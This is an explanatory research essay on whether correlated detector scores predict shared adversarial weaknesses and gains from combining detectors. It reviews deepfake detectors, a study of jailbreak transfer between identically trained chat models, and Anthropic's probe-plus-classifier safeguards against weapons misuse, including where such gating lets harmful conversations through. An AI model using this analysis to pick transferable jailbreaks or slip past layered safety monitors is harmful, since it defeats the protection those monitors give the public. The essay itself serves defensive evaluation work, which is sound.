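Real data usually have a large V. If two neighbouring pixels correlate at 0.98 and have equal variance, the direction in which both brighten has 99 times the variance of the direction in which one brightens and the other darkens. The language-model activations discussed earlier are more extreme, because they hardly vary in most directions. Training doesn't necessarily align detectors along these low-variance directions. Katzir and Elovici argue that where training data are sparse, a network's decision boundary depends largely on its random starting weights.

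For neural networks, the gradients must also stay roughly constant between the validation inputs and the altered ones. Otherwise, r describes the networks' behaviour only near the validation inputs.

One could also add the missing variation artificially. Farmahinifarahani and Lopes found that random inputs were enough to detect similar classifiers when no ordinary inputs were available. For attacks on a particular fake, one could make many copies of it, add small independent noise to every pixel of each copy, and correlate the two detectors' logits over the copies. If the noise is small enough for both detectors to respond linearly, this r estimates the cosine between their gradients at that fake. The method requires only the detectors' scores, and 1,000 copies give the cosine to within about 0.06. The result applies only near that fake.

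If two models give the same output for every possible input, input alterations transfer perfectly between them, as Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. An r of 1 on a validation set is a much weaker condition. In the two-feature example, the detectors with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) would have an r of 1 if the pixel pattern didn't vary across that set, but their gradients would still have a cosine of −0.8.

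Attacks on activations may not transfer between two networks even if their outputs are identical. This matters for probes, which take activations as input. An attacker can change activations fairly directly, for example by feeding a language model optimised vectors in place of words. Gupta and colleagues consider two networks that compute the same function, where the second network's activations are a random rotation of the first's. The best attack on the first network's activations is equally likely to move the second network's output in the intended direction or the opposite one. The average size of its effect on the second network is about √(2/(πH)) of its effect on the first, where H is the number of activations. With 8,192 activations, this is less than 1%. Two probes on the same model avoid this problem if they take the same activations, and the cosine between their weights then measures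 how much of such an attack transfers.

### Could r predict transfer through common causes?

Even so, r might predict that attacks will transfer without guaranteeing it. Detectors with the same pretraining, training data and architecture tend to have both correlated logits and aligned gradients. A high r would then be a sign of common origins, which would make attacks transfer. Klabunde and colleagues note that measures based on gradients rest on the assumption that similar models have similar gradients.

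The argument is strongest for two linear detectors on top of the same frozen network, meaning one that training leaves unchanged. Let J be the table of rates at which each of the network's features changes with each pixel. The gradient of a detector's logit with respect to the pixels is then J'w, where w is its list of weights. With K = JJ', the cosine between two such gradients is

cos θ = w_A'K w_B / √(w_A'K w_A × w_B'K w_B)

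This is the earlier formula for r with K in place of the covariance matrix S. The cosine and r will be similar if the features that vary most between pictures also respond most to small pixel changes. That is plausible for many features, but attacks may succeed by changing features that barely vary between ordinary pictures.

There is some evidence that a common origin makes two models' gradients more similar. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, compared an image classifier with smaller models of the kind companies put on phones. Copies of the classifier with less precise weights, or with some connections removed, had gradients most similar to the original's. Networks trained from scratch had less similar gradients, and a different architecture reduced the similarity further. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports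 that adversarially trained models share a weakness because they focus on the same meaningful regions of an image. It also reports that standard models can share weaknesses if their architectures are closely related.

But detectors with the same architecture don't always share weaknesses. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested two networks with the same architecture, only one of them adversarially trained, and found that small alterations that fooled one rarely fooled the other. They also mapped which pixels each network was sensitive to. The maps of standard networks agreed only weakly, while those of adversarially trained networks were more alike, even across architectures. Training data also matter. Zhang and colleagues found that four common ways of modifying training examples all made a model's gradients less similar to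 those of a standard model.

So the common-causes argument depends on why r is high. If two detectors were built separately and their logits correlate because both follow the labels and are less accurate on blurred images, they may have no common origin that would align their gradients. A within-class correlation that remains high after adjusting for difficulty is better evidence of a common origin. This evidence is most useful when the detectors' origins are unknown, as with two commercial products. If both products are already known to use the same frozen network, r adds less information.

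Detectors with correlated logits can also have different weaknesses if developers train them to. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of an image classifier to have different gradients from the original, and attacks transferred much less often while the copy's accuracy stayed at about 91%. The outputs of two classifiers this accurate would probably still correlate strongly. Conversely, detectors selected for a low r may still share weaknesses, because two detectors on the same frozen network can have uncorrelated logits and nearly parallel gradients, like the pair with weights (1, 3) and (−0.09, 3).

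## What do experiments show about similarity and shared vulnerability?

In experiments, attacks transfer much more often between detectors that share an architecture, pretraining or a training set than between detectors that share none of these. This supports the idea that a high r could predict transfer by revealing common origins. But attempts to predict transfer from measured similarity have had mixed results, and a brief search found no study that used the correlation of logits on unaltered inputs to predict it.

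### Sixty deepfake detectors

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 detectors of manipulated faces, one for every combination of six network architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. Three of the architectures are convolutional networks, which apply small filters across an image, and three are transformers, which relate patches of the image to each other. The pretraining was either general object recognition or face recognition. Four of the training sets each covered one type of manipulation, such as face swapping, and the fifth covered all four. This design let the researchers vary one characteristic while holding the others fixed.

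They altered 2,000 manipulated images to fool each detector in turn, using two published attacks, AutoAttack and CW-EOT. They then tested the altered images on the other 59 detectors, which gave 3,540 combinations of source (the detector the attack was designed to fool) and target (the detector being tested) for each attack. The success rate is the share of altered images that the target passes as authentic, counting only images it flagged before the alteration.

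Both attacks nearly always fooled the source (99.8% and almost 100%). Against all other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded 7.21% of the time on average and CW-EOT 19.52%. The table shows how many percentage points higher the success rate was when source and target shared a characteristic, with their other characteristics held fixed.

| Shared characteristic | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
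| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Type of architecture (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All eight differences are statistically significant, so common origins make transfer more likely. But the relative importance of these origins depends on the attack, which makes it hard to predict transfer from a single number per pair. If one pair of detectors shares only an architecture and another shares only training data, AutoAttack should on average transfer better within the first pair and CW-EOT within the second. Each pair's r is the same for both attacks, so ranking the two pairs by r will usually give the wrong order for one of them.

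Mamede and colleagues suggest that a shared architecture may give detectors similar sensitivities to small changes, that shared data may lead them to learn the same fragile cues, and that the two attacks exploit these similarities to different degrees. They did not measure gradients or internal representations. They also did not correlate the detectors' outputs, so we can't tell from their study whether r would have identified the vulnerable pairs. They trained each combination only once, so we don't know how much two detectors built in exactly the same way would differ.

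The low averages are not very reassuring for someone defending a detector, because an attacker can try several sources. The researchers also counted how many images had at least one altered version that fooled the target. After excluding every source with the target's architecture and every source whose training data included all of the target's manipulated images, they found that the two attacks together fooled the average target on 64.48% of images. CW-EOT alone reached 62.6% and AutoAttack alone 29.7%. With all 59 other detectors as sources, the two attacks together reached 96.4%.

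These figures are upper bounds. Under the stricter rule, each target still had 30 or 40 eligible sources, so there were 60 or 80 altered versions of every image, and an attacker would have to find out which ones worked. The successes were probably also concentrated on certain images or targets. Thirty independent attempts with a 3% success rate each would fool a target on 60% of images. CW-EOT's individual success rates were probably well above 3%, yet 30 or 40 attempts raised its overall success rate only to 62.6%. This would fit Katzir and Elovici's finding that transfer depends mostly on the starting image.

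### Attacks that transfer in only one direction

*RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested seven detectors of AI-generated images, most of which had different designers. It measured an attack's success by how much the target's AUC fell, as a percentage of its original value. Three of the detectors use CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions. At medium strength, attacks on any of these three reduced the AUC of the other two by at least 77.6%, but reduced the AUC of two closely related convolutional detectors by at most 5.5%. Attacks on either of those two reduced the other's AUC by more than 93%.

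A pooled correlation would probably be misleading for one pair of detectors in these results. Eddoubi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's features and a convolutional network on the same dataset, and their AUCs on unaltered images were 0.95 and 0.99. If logits are normally distributed within each class, detectors with these AUCs would have a pooled correlation of about 0.65 on a balanced set even if their logits were uncorrelated within each class. Yet attacks on the linear classifier reduced the convolutional network's AUC by only 5.5%, and attacks on the network reduced the classifier's by only 7.3%. The within-class correlation might have been low enough to suggest weak transfer, but Eddoubi and colleagues don't report it.

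Attacks can also transfer much better in one direction than in the other. Attacks on one of the convolutional detectors reduced the AUC of a detector with a newer convolutional design by 90.8%, while attacks in the opposite direction reduced AUC by 7.7%. The correlation r is the same in both directions, so it can't account for this asymmetry. CKA and the cosine between gradients have the same limitation. The asymmetry may come from differences in how far the detectors' logits lie from their thresholds, or in how smooth the detectors are.

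When the researchers designed attacks against six of the seven detectors at once, the AUC of the remaining one fell by 55% to 98%. This is less surprising for the two related convolutional detectors, because the six included a close relative of each. But attacks designed against all seven also reduced the AUCs of five independently trained detectors by 20% to 81%. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) likewise reports that detectors which judge images by reconstructing them remained highly vulnerable to transferred attacks when the attacker didn't know their training data or method. So an unusual architecture or private training data may prevent attacks from transferring from one source without making a detector robust.

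### Identically trained language models

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, studied the same question in chat models. They asked whether models with the same training would fail on the same jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model comply with a harmful request it should refuse.

The researchers started from 75 language models with a billion parameters each. They used 25 data recipes, which are different ways of choosing and filtering the pretraining text, and did three separate pretraining runs per recipe. They then gave each model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. Its failure rate on a prompt was the share of usable responses that another model classified as non-refusals.

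They then calculated Pearson's correlation between the failure rates of each pair of models, correcting for the noise from sampling only 20 responses. The table also shows how often a prompt that succeeded at least 90% of the time on one model did so on the other.

| What the two models share | Correlation of failure rates | Prompts that also succeed at least 90% of the time on the other model |
|---|---|---|
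| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Data recipe, but not the run | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

The order of the three correlations was the same in all 25 data recipes. Errors by the judge could have inflated the measured similarity of models from the same run, because such models give nearly identical responses. To check this, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand. Models from the same run were still more similar, but the difference was smaller with the hand labels (0.156) than with the judge's labels (0.203), both without the noise correction.

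Repeating a pretraining run did not reproduce its weaknesses. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice, with the same starting weights and data order, but small numerical differences in the computation made the results diverge. After safety training, models from different repeats correlated at 0.844 on average, much closer to the 0.814 for separate runs of that recipe than to the 0.985 for models from one run. Sharing only the starting weights, or only the data order, had no detectable effect.

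For the common-causes argument, this suggests that sharing trained weights matters much more than sharing a recipe. It may also help explain the deepfake results, since detectors with the same architecture and pretraining presumably started from the same pretrained weights. The small effect of the data recipe is consistent with the large effect of pretraining among the deepfake detectors. The 25 recipes are all collections of text for general language models, whereas object recognition and face recognition are different tasks with very different images.

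The failure rates were also distinctive enough to identify a model's origin. For each of the 75 runs, the researchers took one of its two models and searched 75 candidates, one from each run, for the model with the most similar failure rates. They found the right run every time, and 98% of the time with only 50 randomly chosen prompts. This suggests that correlations could help show whether two commercial detectors share a base network. But both models from each run had received the same kind of safety training, and two companies would probably train their detectors more differently. The test also depended on comparing correlations. A correlation of 0.81 would not by itself have shown a shared origin, because it was typical of models from separate runs.

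### What remains after removing prompt difficulty

Much of the correlation between separate runs came from prompt differences that affected all the models. Models tend to refuse blunt requests and to fail on the strongest jailbreaks, so the failure rates of any two models will be positively correlated. Input difficulty causes the same problem for detectors.

The researchers could partly remove this effect because 1,212 of the prompts combine one of 300 harmful requests with one of 91 templates, which are reusable text placed around a request. For each model, they estimated how effective each template was and how readily the model complied with each request. They subtracted both estimates from the failure rates and correlated what was left, which reflects how well a particular template works with a particular request.

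The subtraction raised the difference between the same-run correlation and the correlation across separate runs of the same recipe from 0.210 to 0.525. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, separate runs must have correlated at no more than about 0.79 before the subtraction and about 0.48 after it, apart from estimation error. Models from the same run therefore agreed on much more than which templates and requests were generally effective.

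As with detectors, the correlation that disappeared wasn't necessarily spurious. A template that works on every model may exploit a weakness they all share, so the unadjusted correlation is more relevant to whether a jailbreak that works on one model will also work on the other.

### Why a correlation of 0.8 can leave a different best template

In 67% of pairs of models from the same pretraining run, the same template worked best on both models. For pairs from separate runs of the same recipe, this fell to 27%.

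Two models whose failure rates correlate at 0.8 can still have different best templates. At that correlation, one model's failure rates account for 64% of the variance in the other's, and the remaining differences have a standard deviation 0.6 times that of the failure rates. Several of the 91 templates usually have success rates close to the highest, so differences of this size often change which one is best. If two models' success rates for the 91 templates were jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, the same template would be best for both only about 30% of the time. This is close to the observed 27%, although a template's success rate is an average over 5 to 24 prompts and needn't correlate at exactly 0.8.

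Many of these changes of order overturned sizable leads. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed on a model from a separate run 25.3% of the time, compared with 2.2% on another model from the same run. Even leads of more than 20 points reversed 8.9% of the time between separate runs.

The first model's jailbreaks can still work on the second model even when the two have different best templates. The researchers took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and measured how often they worked on another. On a model from a separate run of the same recipe, these prompts succeeded 93% as often as on the first model. So the two models had largely the same weaknesses, but testing one was a poor way to find the other's greatest weakness.

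r ignores constant differences, so it also doesn't measure how often each model fails. The data recipe had little effect on which prompts succeeded, but it accounted for 49% of the variance in average failure rate between models.

### How far does this carry over to detectors?

The study measured the failure rates of chat models, not the logits of detectors. Failure rates lie between 0 and 1, so two prompts that a model always refuses both get a rate of 0, even if the model comes much closer to complying with one of them. A logit would preserve such differences. The models were small, and larger ones with more extensive safety training might differ from each other more or less than these did.

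All of the prompts in the main comparison were attacks, so the correlation measures shared vulnerability directly, whereas the correlation between two detectors' logits on a validation set measures how similarly they behave on ordinary inputs. The closest equivalent for detectors would be the within-class correlation of two safety classifiers' logits over a set of jailbreaks. Because the prompts came from public collections, the study doesn't show how often an attack optimised against one model would work on another.

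The statistical point about the best template also applies to detectors, since two detectors whose logits correlate at 0.8 can easily have different worst inputs. The percentages can't be carried over because they depend on the number of templates and on how close together the best ones are. The finding that shared weights matter more than a shared recipe plausibly holds for detectors too, but testing it would require training detectors on each of several separately pretrained networks.

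### Predicting transfer from internal similarity

A few studies have tried to predict how well attacks transfer between networks by comparing the networks' internal features. In *Towards Predicting the Success of Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations*, Dale, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used five image networks and three datasets (everyday objects, clothing and aerial photographs). For each pair of networks, they placed both networks' features on the same two-dimensional map and measured the distance between the two sets of points. They compared this distance with one network's accuracy on images altered to fool the other.

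The study reports a Pearson correlation of 0.56 between shared features and successful transfer, but its data seem to show the opposite. It calculates a negative correlation between distance and the target's accuracy, so networks with more similar features had higher accuracy on the altered images. Because the study counts an attack as successful when the target's accuracy is low, attacks were less successful between similar networks.

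Even this reversed relationship comes mostly from pooling the three datasets. Recalculating the correlation from the published table gives −0.57 overall, but −0.14 for clothing, 0.04 for aerial photographs and 0.39 for everyday objects. On clothing, the average distance between the networks' features was 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the targets' average accuracy was only 0.37. On everyday objects, the distance was 0.27 and the accuracy 0.93. These differences between datasets produce an overall correlation, just as differences between classes raise the pooled correlation of two detectors' logits. Only the result for everyday objects supports the study's claim, and it comes from 17 pairs involving only five networks.

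Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, used CKA to measure the similarity of 20 convolutional image networks. They tried several kinds of correlation and found no consistent relationship between similarity and the success of transferred attacks. For some attacks, the two most similar networks had one of the lowest transfer rates. But CKA ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, and for most of the attacks the average success rate was above 90% and varied by only a few percentage points. With so little variation, a real relationship could be hard to see.

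They had more success with a decision tree, which predicts a value through a series of yes-or-no splits. Its inputs were the similarity scores and the number of layers in each network. For two groups of attacks, its predictions were within one percentage point of the true success rate in 71% to 96% of held-out cases. For all attacks together, however, its errors were larger than those from always predicting the average. The same was true for the two attacks whose success varied most, where predictions would be most useful.

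It isn't clear that similarity was responsible for the good predictions either. The number of layers can reveal which network is the target, and Klause and Bunzel report average attack success rates from 68% to 87%, depending on the target. They held out a random fifth of the data, so the tree had probably seen most of the networks in other pairs during training. A stricter test would hold out whole networks.

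Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, nevertheless propose using CKA to choose source models for security tests, with at least one similar to the model under test and at least one dissimilar. Using both kinds makes sense if nobody knows which will produce more successful attacks. But they offer no new measurements to support the proposal, and the CKA study is weak evidence for the thresholds they suggest, about 0.55 and 0.35.

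Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that among 20 language models, jailbreaks never transferred weakly between pairs with highly similar internal representations, but they also transferred strongly between some less similar pairs. If logits behaved the same way, a high r between two detectors would suggest shared weaknesses, but a low r would not rule them out.

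None of these studies tested r, which could predict transfer better or worse than internal similarity does. Gradient similarity seems more promising than either, since *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* found that it closely tracked transfer between classifiers of handwritten digits, but measuring it usually requires access to both models.

### An experiment that would settle the question

The missing experiment would measure r on ordinary images for many pairs of detectors and check whether attacks transfer more often in pairs with a higher r. Mamede and colleagues have already published the transfer results for all 3,540 combinations of their detectors, along with the attacked images and the detectors' configurations. Someone with the 60 trained detectors would only have to run them on real and manipulated faces that have not been attacked and correlate their logits.

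The set should include all four types of manipulation and exclude the 2,000 images used in the attacks. For each of the 1,770 detector pairs, the researchers would compute the pooled correlation, separate correlations for real and manipulated images, and a correlation adjusted for difficulty using other detectors. I expect the correlation on manipulated images to be the most informative, because the attacks start from manipulated images.

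The analysis would have to account for differences between individual detectors. Some targets are easy to fool whatever the source, for example because their logits on fakes are barely above the threshold, and some sources produce attacks that work on almost every target. Comparing different sources for the same target, and different targets for the same source, would remove most of these effects. Testing random alterations of the same size would also help, by showing how many fakes each target misses without a deliberate attack. Eddoubi and colleagues found that random noise reduced their detectors' AUCs by 10% to 16%, compared with 65% to 87% for attacks of the same size.

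A positive relationship between r and transfer would not alone show that r is useful. Detectors with the same training data probably have more correlated logits, and we already know attacks transfer better between them. The researchers should therefore test whether r still predicts transfer among pairs with equally similar architectures, pretraining and training data. If it does, r would be worth measuring even for detectors with known origins. If r predicts transfer only when they don't control for these characteristics, it would still be useful for commercial detectors whose origins are secret.

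The predictions should also be tested on detectors that weren't used to fit them. Holding out all the detectors with one architecture would better match the situation of someone assessing an unfamiliar product. Holding out random pairs would be too easy a test, because every detector appears in 59 pairs. For the same reason, the uncertainty should be calculated as if there were 60 observations rather than 1,770.

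An important drawback of these 60 detectors is that their average AUC on a mixture of manipulations was only 0.75, although those trained on one type of manipulation averaged 0.93 on that type. Many of the differences in r would therefore come from which manipulations each detector had learned to recognise. Two accurate detectors for the same manipulations might both have a high r with many other detectors but differ greatly in their vulnerabilities. People most need to know whether r is informative in this case, so the experiment should be repeated with accurate detectors, including several separately trained copies of each design.

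It should also include pairs built to have a high r but dissimilar gradients, for example by fine-tuning a copy of a detector, as Hong and colleagues did with their classifier. If attacks rarely transfer within these pairs, r may still predict transfer between ordinary detectors, but it would fail for detectors whose developers have deliberately made them different in this way.

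## Does low correlation mean that combining detectors helps?

A second detector is worth adding if it catches fakes that the first one misses without raising too many false alarms. A low correlation between the two detectors' logits makes this more likely. But the benefit also depends on how good the second detector is, where the thresholds are and how the scores are combined.

### Joint misses

The simplest combination flags an image if either detector flags it, so the only fakes that get through are joint misses. If the detectors miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the fakes,

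joint misses = p₁p₂ + φ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where φ is Pearson's correlation between the two lists of misses (1 for a miss, 0 for a catch). The formula is exact for any two detectors tested on the same fakes, because it only rearranges the definition of a correlation.

Suppose each detector misses 10% of fakes. If their misses are unrelated, 1% of fakes get past both. If φ is 0.5, that rises to 5.5%, and the second detector catches 45% of the fakes the first one misses instead of 90%. So a positive φ reduces the benefit of a second detector but doesn't remove it, as *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* points out.

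φ can reach 1 only if both detectors have the same miss rate. If one misses 10% and the other 1%, φ is at most 0.30. It reaches that value when the weaker detector also misses everything that the better one misses, in which case adding the weaker detector catches nothing new. A φ of 0.30 can therefore mean complete redundancy.

Flagging an image when either detector flags it catches more fakes but also raises more false alarms. If two detectors each flag 1% of real images and their false alarms are unrelated, together they will flag nearly 2%. A single detector would also catch more fakes if its threshold were lowered until it flagged that many real images. A fair test therefore compares the combination with the best single detector at the same false alarm rate.

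### From logit correlation to φ

φ is not the correlation of the logits, even if both are computed among fakes alone, because φ uses only which side of the threshold each logit is on. Suppose the logits of fakes are jointly normal with a within-class correlation of c. If each threshold is at the median, so that each detector misses half of the fakes,

φ = (2/π) × arcsin(c)

For c = 0.8 this gives 0.59. Other thresholds have no formula this simple, but the joint misses can be calculated numerically from the normal distribution.

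| Fakes each detector misses | Joint misses if c = 0 | φ if c = 0.5 | Joint misses if c = 0.5 | φ if c = 0.8 | Joint misses if c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 0.33 | 33% | 0.59 | 40% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.25 | 3.2% | 0.51 | 5.6% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.12 | 0.13% | 0.37 | 0.38% |

As misses become rarer, φ falls even if the logits and their correlation stay the same. A lower φ between two very accurate detectors is therefore not evidence that they work more differently than two mediocre ones. It also doesn't mean that assuming independence is safer. With c = 0.8, joint misses are 5.6 times as common as independence would predict when the miss rate is 10%, and 38 times as common when it is 1%.

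The table also assumes that logits are normally distributed, which can be badly wrong for the hardest fakes. Suppose two detectors' logits are unrelated on 99% of fakes, with a standard deviation of 1, and each detector misses 1% of these. The other 1% of fakes come from a new generator, and both detectors score them 5 points lower on average, so both miss nearly all of them. The correlation over all the fakes is only 0.20. If the logits were normal with that correlation and the same miss rates, both detectors would miss about 0.1% of the fakes, but in this example both miss 1%.

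### How good does the second detector have to be?

Developers often average the logits instead of combining verdicts. For normally distributed logits there is a formula for how much this can help. As before, d₁ and d₂ measure how far each detector separates the classes, and c is the within-class correlation, the same for fakes and real images. The best weighted sum of the two logits separates the classes by

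d = √( d₁² + (d₂ − c × d₁)² / (1 − c²) )

The table applies this to a first detector with d₁ = 3, using the best weights and a threshold that flags 1% of real images.

| Second detector's d₂ | c | d of the combination | Fakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| no second detector | – | 3.00 | 25% |
| 3 | 0 | 4.24 | 3% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3.46 | 13% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 3.16 | 20% |
| 2.4 | 0.8 | 3.00 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 3.04 | 24% |
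| 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 25% |

When two detectors are equally good, a lower correlation means a larger gain from combining them. But a weak detector whose logits are uncorrelated with the first detector's (d₂ = 0.5, c = 0) helps less than a detector that is as good as the first and has a correlation of 0.8 with it. A detector that outputs random numbers has a correlation of 0 with every other detector, and the best weight for it is 0. Giving it equal weight would reduce the combination's d to 2.12, and the combination would miss 58% of fakes.

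A second detector can also be good and still add nothing when d₂ = c × d₁. In the row with d₂ = 2.4, the second detector has an AUC of 0.955, but everything useful in its logit is already in the first detector's logit.

A detector that can't separate the classes may still help if its logit correlates strongly with the first detector's. With d₂ = 0 and c = 0.5, the combination has a d of 3.46, the same as with an equally accurate second detector at the same correlation. The second detector's logit then measures something irrelevant to the classes, such as brightness, that also affects the first detector's logit, and the best weighted sum subtracts it.

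Singh and colleagues combined the scores of five detectors, one of which was nearly random, with an AUC of 0.62 on their face pictures. When they refitted the combination without that detector, the combined AUC fell by only 0.0003. Choosing detectors by low correlation alone would tend to favour one like this.

### Groups of three or more

Earlier research on ensembles, which are groups of models whose outputs are combined, reached a similar conclusion. Kuncheva and Whitaker compared ten measures of diversity in 2003. According to *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, they found that diversity only loosely predicts an ensemble's accuracy.

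One reason is that pairwise correlations don't determine how well a larger group performs when combined. Suppose three detectors each miss 10% of fakes, and every pair has 2% joint misses, so φ is 0.11 for every pair. If all three pairs miss the same 2%, a majority vote misses 2% of fakes, and so does a rule that flags an image when any detector does. If each pair misses a different 2%, a majority vote misses 6% and the any-detector rule misses none. Which group is better therefore depends on the rule, even though their pairwise correlations are identical.

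Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment tested N-version programming, which uses separately written versions of a program. Singh and colleagues cite it for the finding that such versions fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

### Does low correlation explain the gain at Anthropic?

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, provides the clearest practical case for combining detectors with less correlated scores. It tested detectors that stop people from getting the chatbot Claude's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One was a linear probe on the activations of the protected model, Claude Sonnet 4. The other two were external classifiers, which are separate language models that examine the conversation itself. The small one was a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and the extra-small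 one was about a third of its size.

The researchers used about 7,000 conversations in which people had tried to get past the safeguards. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. They then combined pairs of detectors with a weighted average of their logits:

combined logit = α × first logit + (1 − α) × second logit

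The probe and the small classifier had a lower rank correlation than the two external classifiers had with each other. Averaging the probe with the small classifier also gave the lowest attack success rate, substantially below that of either detector alone, while averaging the two external classifiers gave only a modest improvement. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the combination works because the probe uses signals the external classifiers don't.

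This is plausible because the probe uses the protected model's internal activations, which the external classifiers can't access. The probe also had a lower correlation with the small classifier, even though it was trained to predict another external classifier's graded scores. The combinations had to meet the same 0.1% limit on flagging ordinary conversations, so their advantage doesn't come simply from flagging more of everything.

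But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correlation, since the probe was also a better detector than the extra-small classifier. The probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching the small classifier. The formula for d shows how much this could matter. Suppose the small classifier has a d of 3 and correlates at 0.7 with each of two possible partners. A partner with a d of 2.5 raises the combined d to 3.05, while one with a d of 2.9 raises it to 3.20. The better partner adds about four times as much at the same correlation.

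The correlation also comes mostly from attacks the detectors catch, since a 1.4% miss rate leaves only about 100 misses among 7,000 attacks. Comparing the two lists of misses would have given φ directly.

The researchers chose α for each pair on the same conversations they used for testing, which tends to make a combination look better than it is. This probably matters little for the probe and the small classifier, because equal weights did nearly as well. A better test of their explanation would pair the small classifier with each of several equally accurate detectors whose correlations with it differ, and check whether lower correlation gives a larger gain.

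In the system Anthropic then built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe checks every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier. For those conversations, the final score weights the probe's logit by 0.55 and the classifier's by 0.45. Running the classifier on so little traffic saves most of the computation, but it also limits which of the probe's errors the classifier can correct. If the probe gives a harmful conversation a very low score, the conversation never reaches the classifier, even if the classifier would have scored it much higher.

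*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of recent research, describes a similar system from Google DeepMind, in which a probe passed 8% of traffic to the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone. This is more evidence that such combinations can work, though the digest doesn't report the correlation between the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Deepfake detectors that use different cues

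A study of deepfakes comes closer to separating the effect of using different cues from the effect of using better detectors. Many deepfakes consist of a generated face blended into a real picture, which leaves traces where the two meet. In *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis*, Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2026) trained a detector called BlenD to detect these traces. Its training set contained no actual deepfakes, only real faces and copies of them blended with themselves.

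They also measured how strongly other detectors responded to blending. One of these, FS-VFM, was less sensitive to it than its competitors. It separated real faces from self-blended ones with an AUC of 0.906, compared with 0.976 for GenD-PE, another recent detector. The researchers then averaged the probabilities of various detectors and calculated the mean AUC over 15 datasets.

| Detectors | AUC of each | AUC of the average |
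|---|---|---|
| BlenD and FS-VFM | 0.913 and 0.900 | 0.940 |
| BlenD and GenD-PE | 0.913 and 0.904 | 0.931 |
| GenD-DINO and GenD-CLIP | 0.907 and 0.905 | 0.919 |

FS-VFM was slightly worse than GenD-PE on its own but improved BlenD more when combined with it, so individual accuracy can't explain the difference between the first two rows. The two GenD detectors in the last row use different pretrained networks but the same training method and data, and combining them helped less. Adding more detectors to BlenD and FS-VFM helped little, and the average of all five was also 0.940.

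These results support the idea that detectors using different cues work well in combination. They don't show whether logit correlations would have identified the best pair, because Yermakov and colleagues don't report any. BlenD's training images also differed from those of the other detectors, which could explain some of the benefit of combining it with them.

### Requiring two detectors to agree

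In a court case, wrongly calling a real photograph fake may be worse than missing a fake, so an investigator might require two detectors to agree. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026) tested this with three open detectors on 2,000 pictures from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 2,000 real photographs.

| Rule | Fakes caught | Real photographs flagged |
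|---|---|---|
| Detector M-A alone | 85.0% | 16.8% |
| Detector M-B alone | 79.1% | 5.5% |
| Detector M-C alone | 7.5% | 0.1% |
| At least one detector | 95.7% | 20.7% |
| At least two detectors | 69.5% | 1.7% |
| All three detectors | 6.5% | 0% |

Requiring two detectors to agree, rather than acting on any single detector's verdict, removed more than nine tenths of the false alarms and lost about a quarter of the detected fakes. A stricter threshold on one detector would also reduce false alarms, but Ali leaves that comparison to future work. A rough calculation favours requiring agreement. If M-B's logits are normal with equal spread in both classes, and its threshold is tightened until it flags 1.7% of photographs, it would catch about 61% of fakes, compared with 69.5% for the two-detector rule.

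When two detectors must agree to flag an image, low correlation helps only on real images, where it makes shared false alarms rare. High correlation is better on fakes, because a fake gets through if either detector misses it. The two-detector rule caught 69.5% of fakes. If all three detectors' verdicts had been independent within each class, it would have caught the same share but flagged only 0.9% of photographs. A single correlation over both classes can't show this difference between fakes and real images.

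Ali also measured φ between the detectors' verdicts on fakes. In a subset that included a commercial detector and a watermark check, the highest value was 0.35. Among the detectors that estimate whether an image is fake, M-A and M-C were the least similar pair, with a φ of about 0.02 over all 2,000 fakes. But flagging an image when either detector flagged it caught only 18 more fakes than using M-A alone, because M-C caught so few.

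M-C's problem was largely its threshold. Its scores separated fakes from photographs, but at a much lower threshold than the default. With a better threshold, it might have been useful in combination with another detector. The logit correlation has an advantage over φ here because it doesn't depend on the thresholds.

### Do detectors need different architectures?

Singh and colleagues also compared the verdicts of five detectors, three of which share an architecture called AIDE but differ in their training data. On average, two detectors disagreed on 34.2% of images at the default threshold. The two that disagreed least, on 14.1%, were both versions of AIDE. The researchers conclude that errors are independent between architectures but not between versions of the same architecture.

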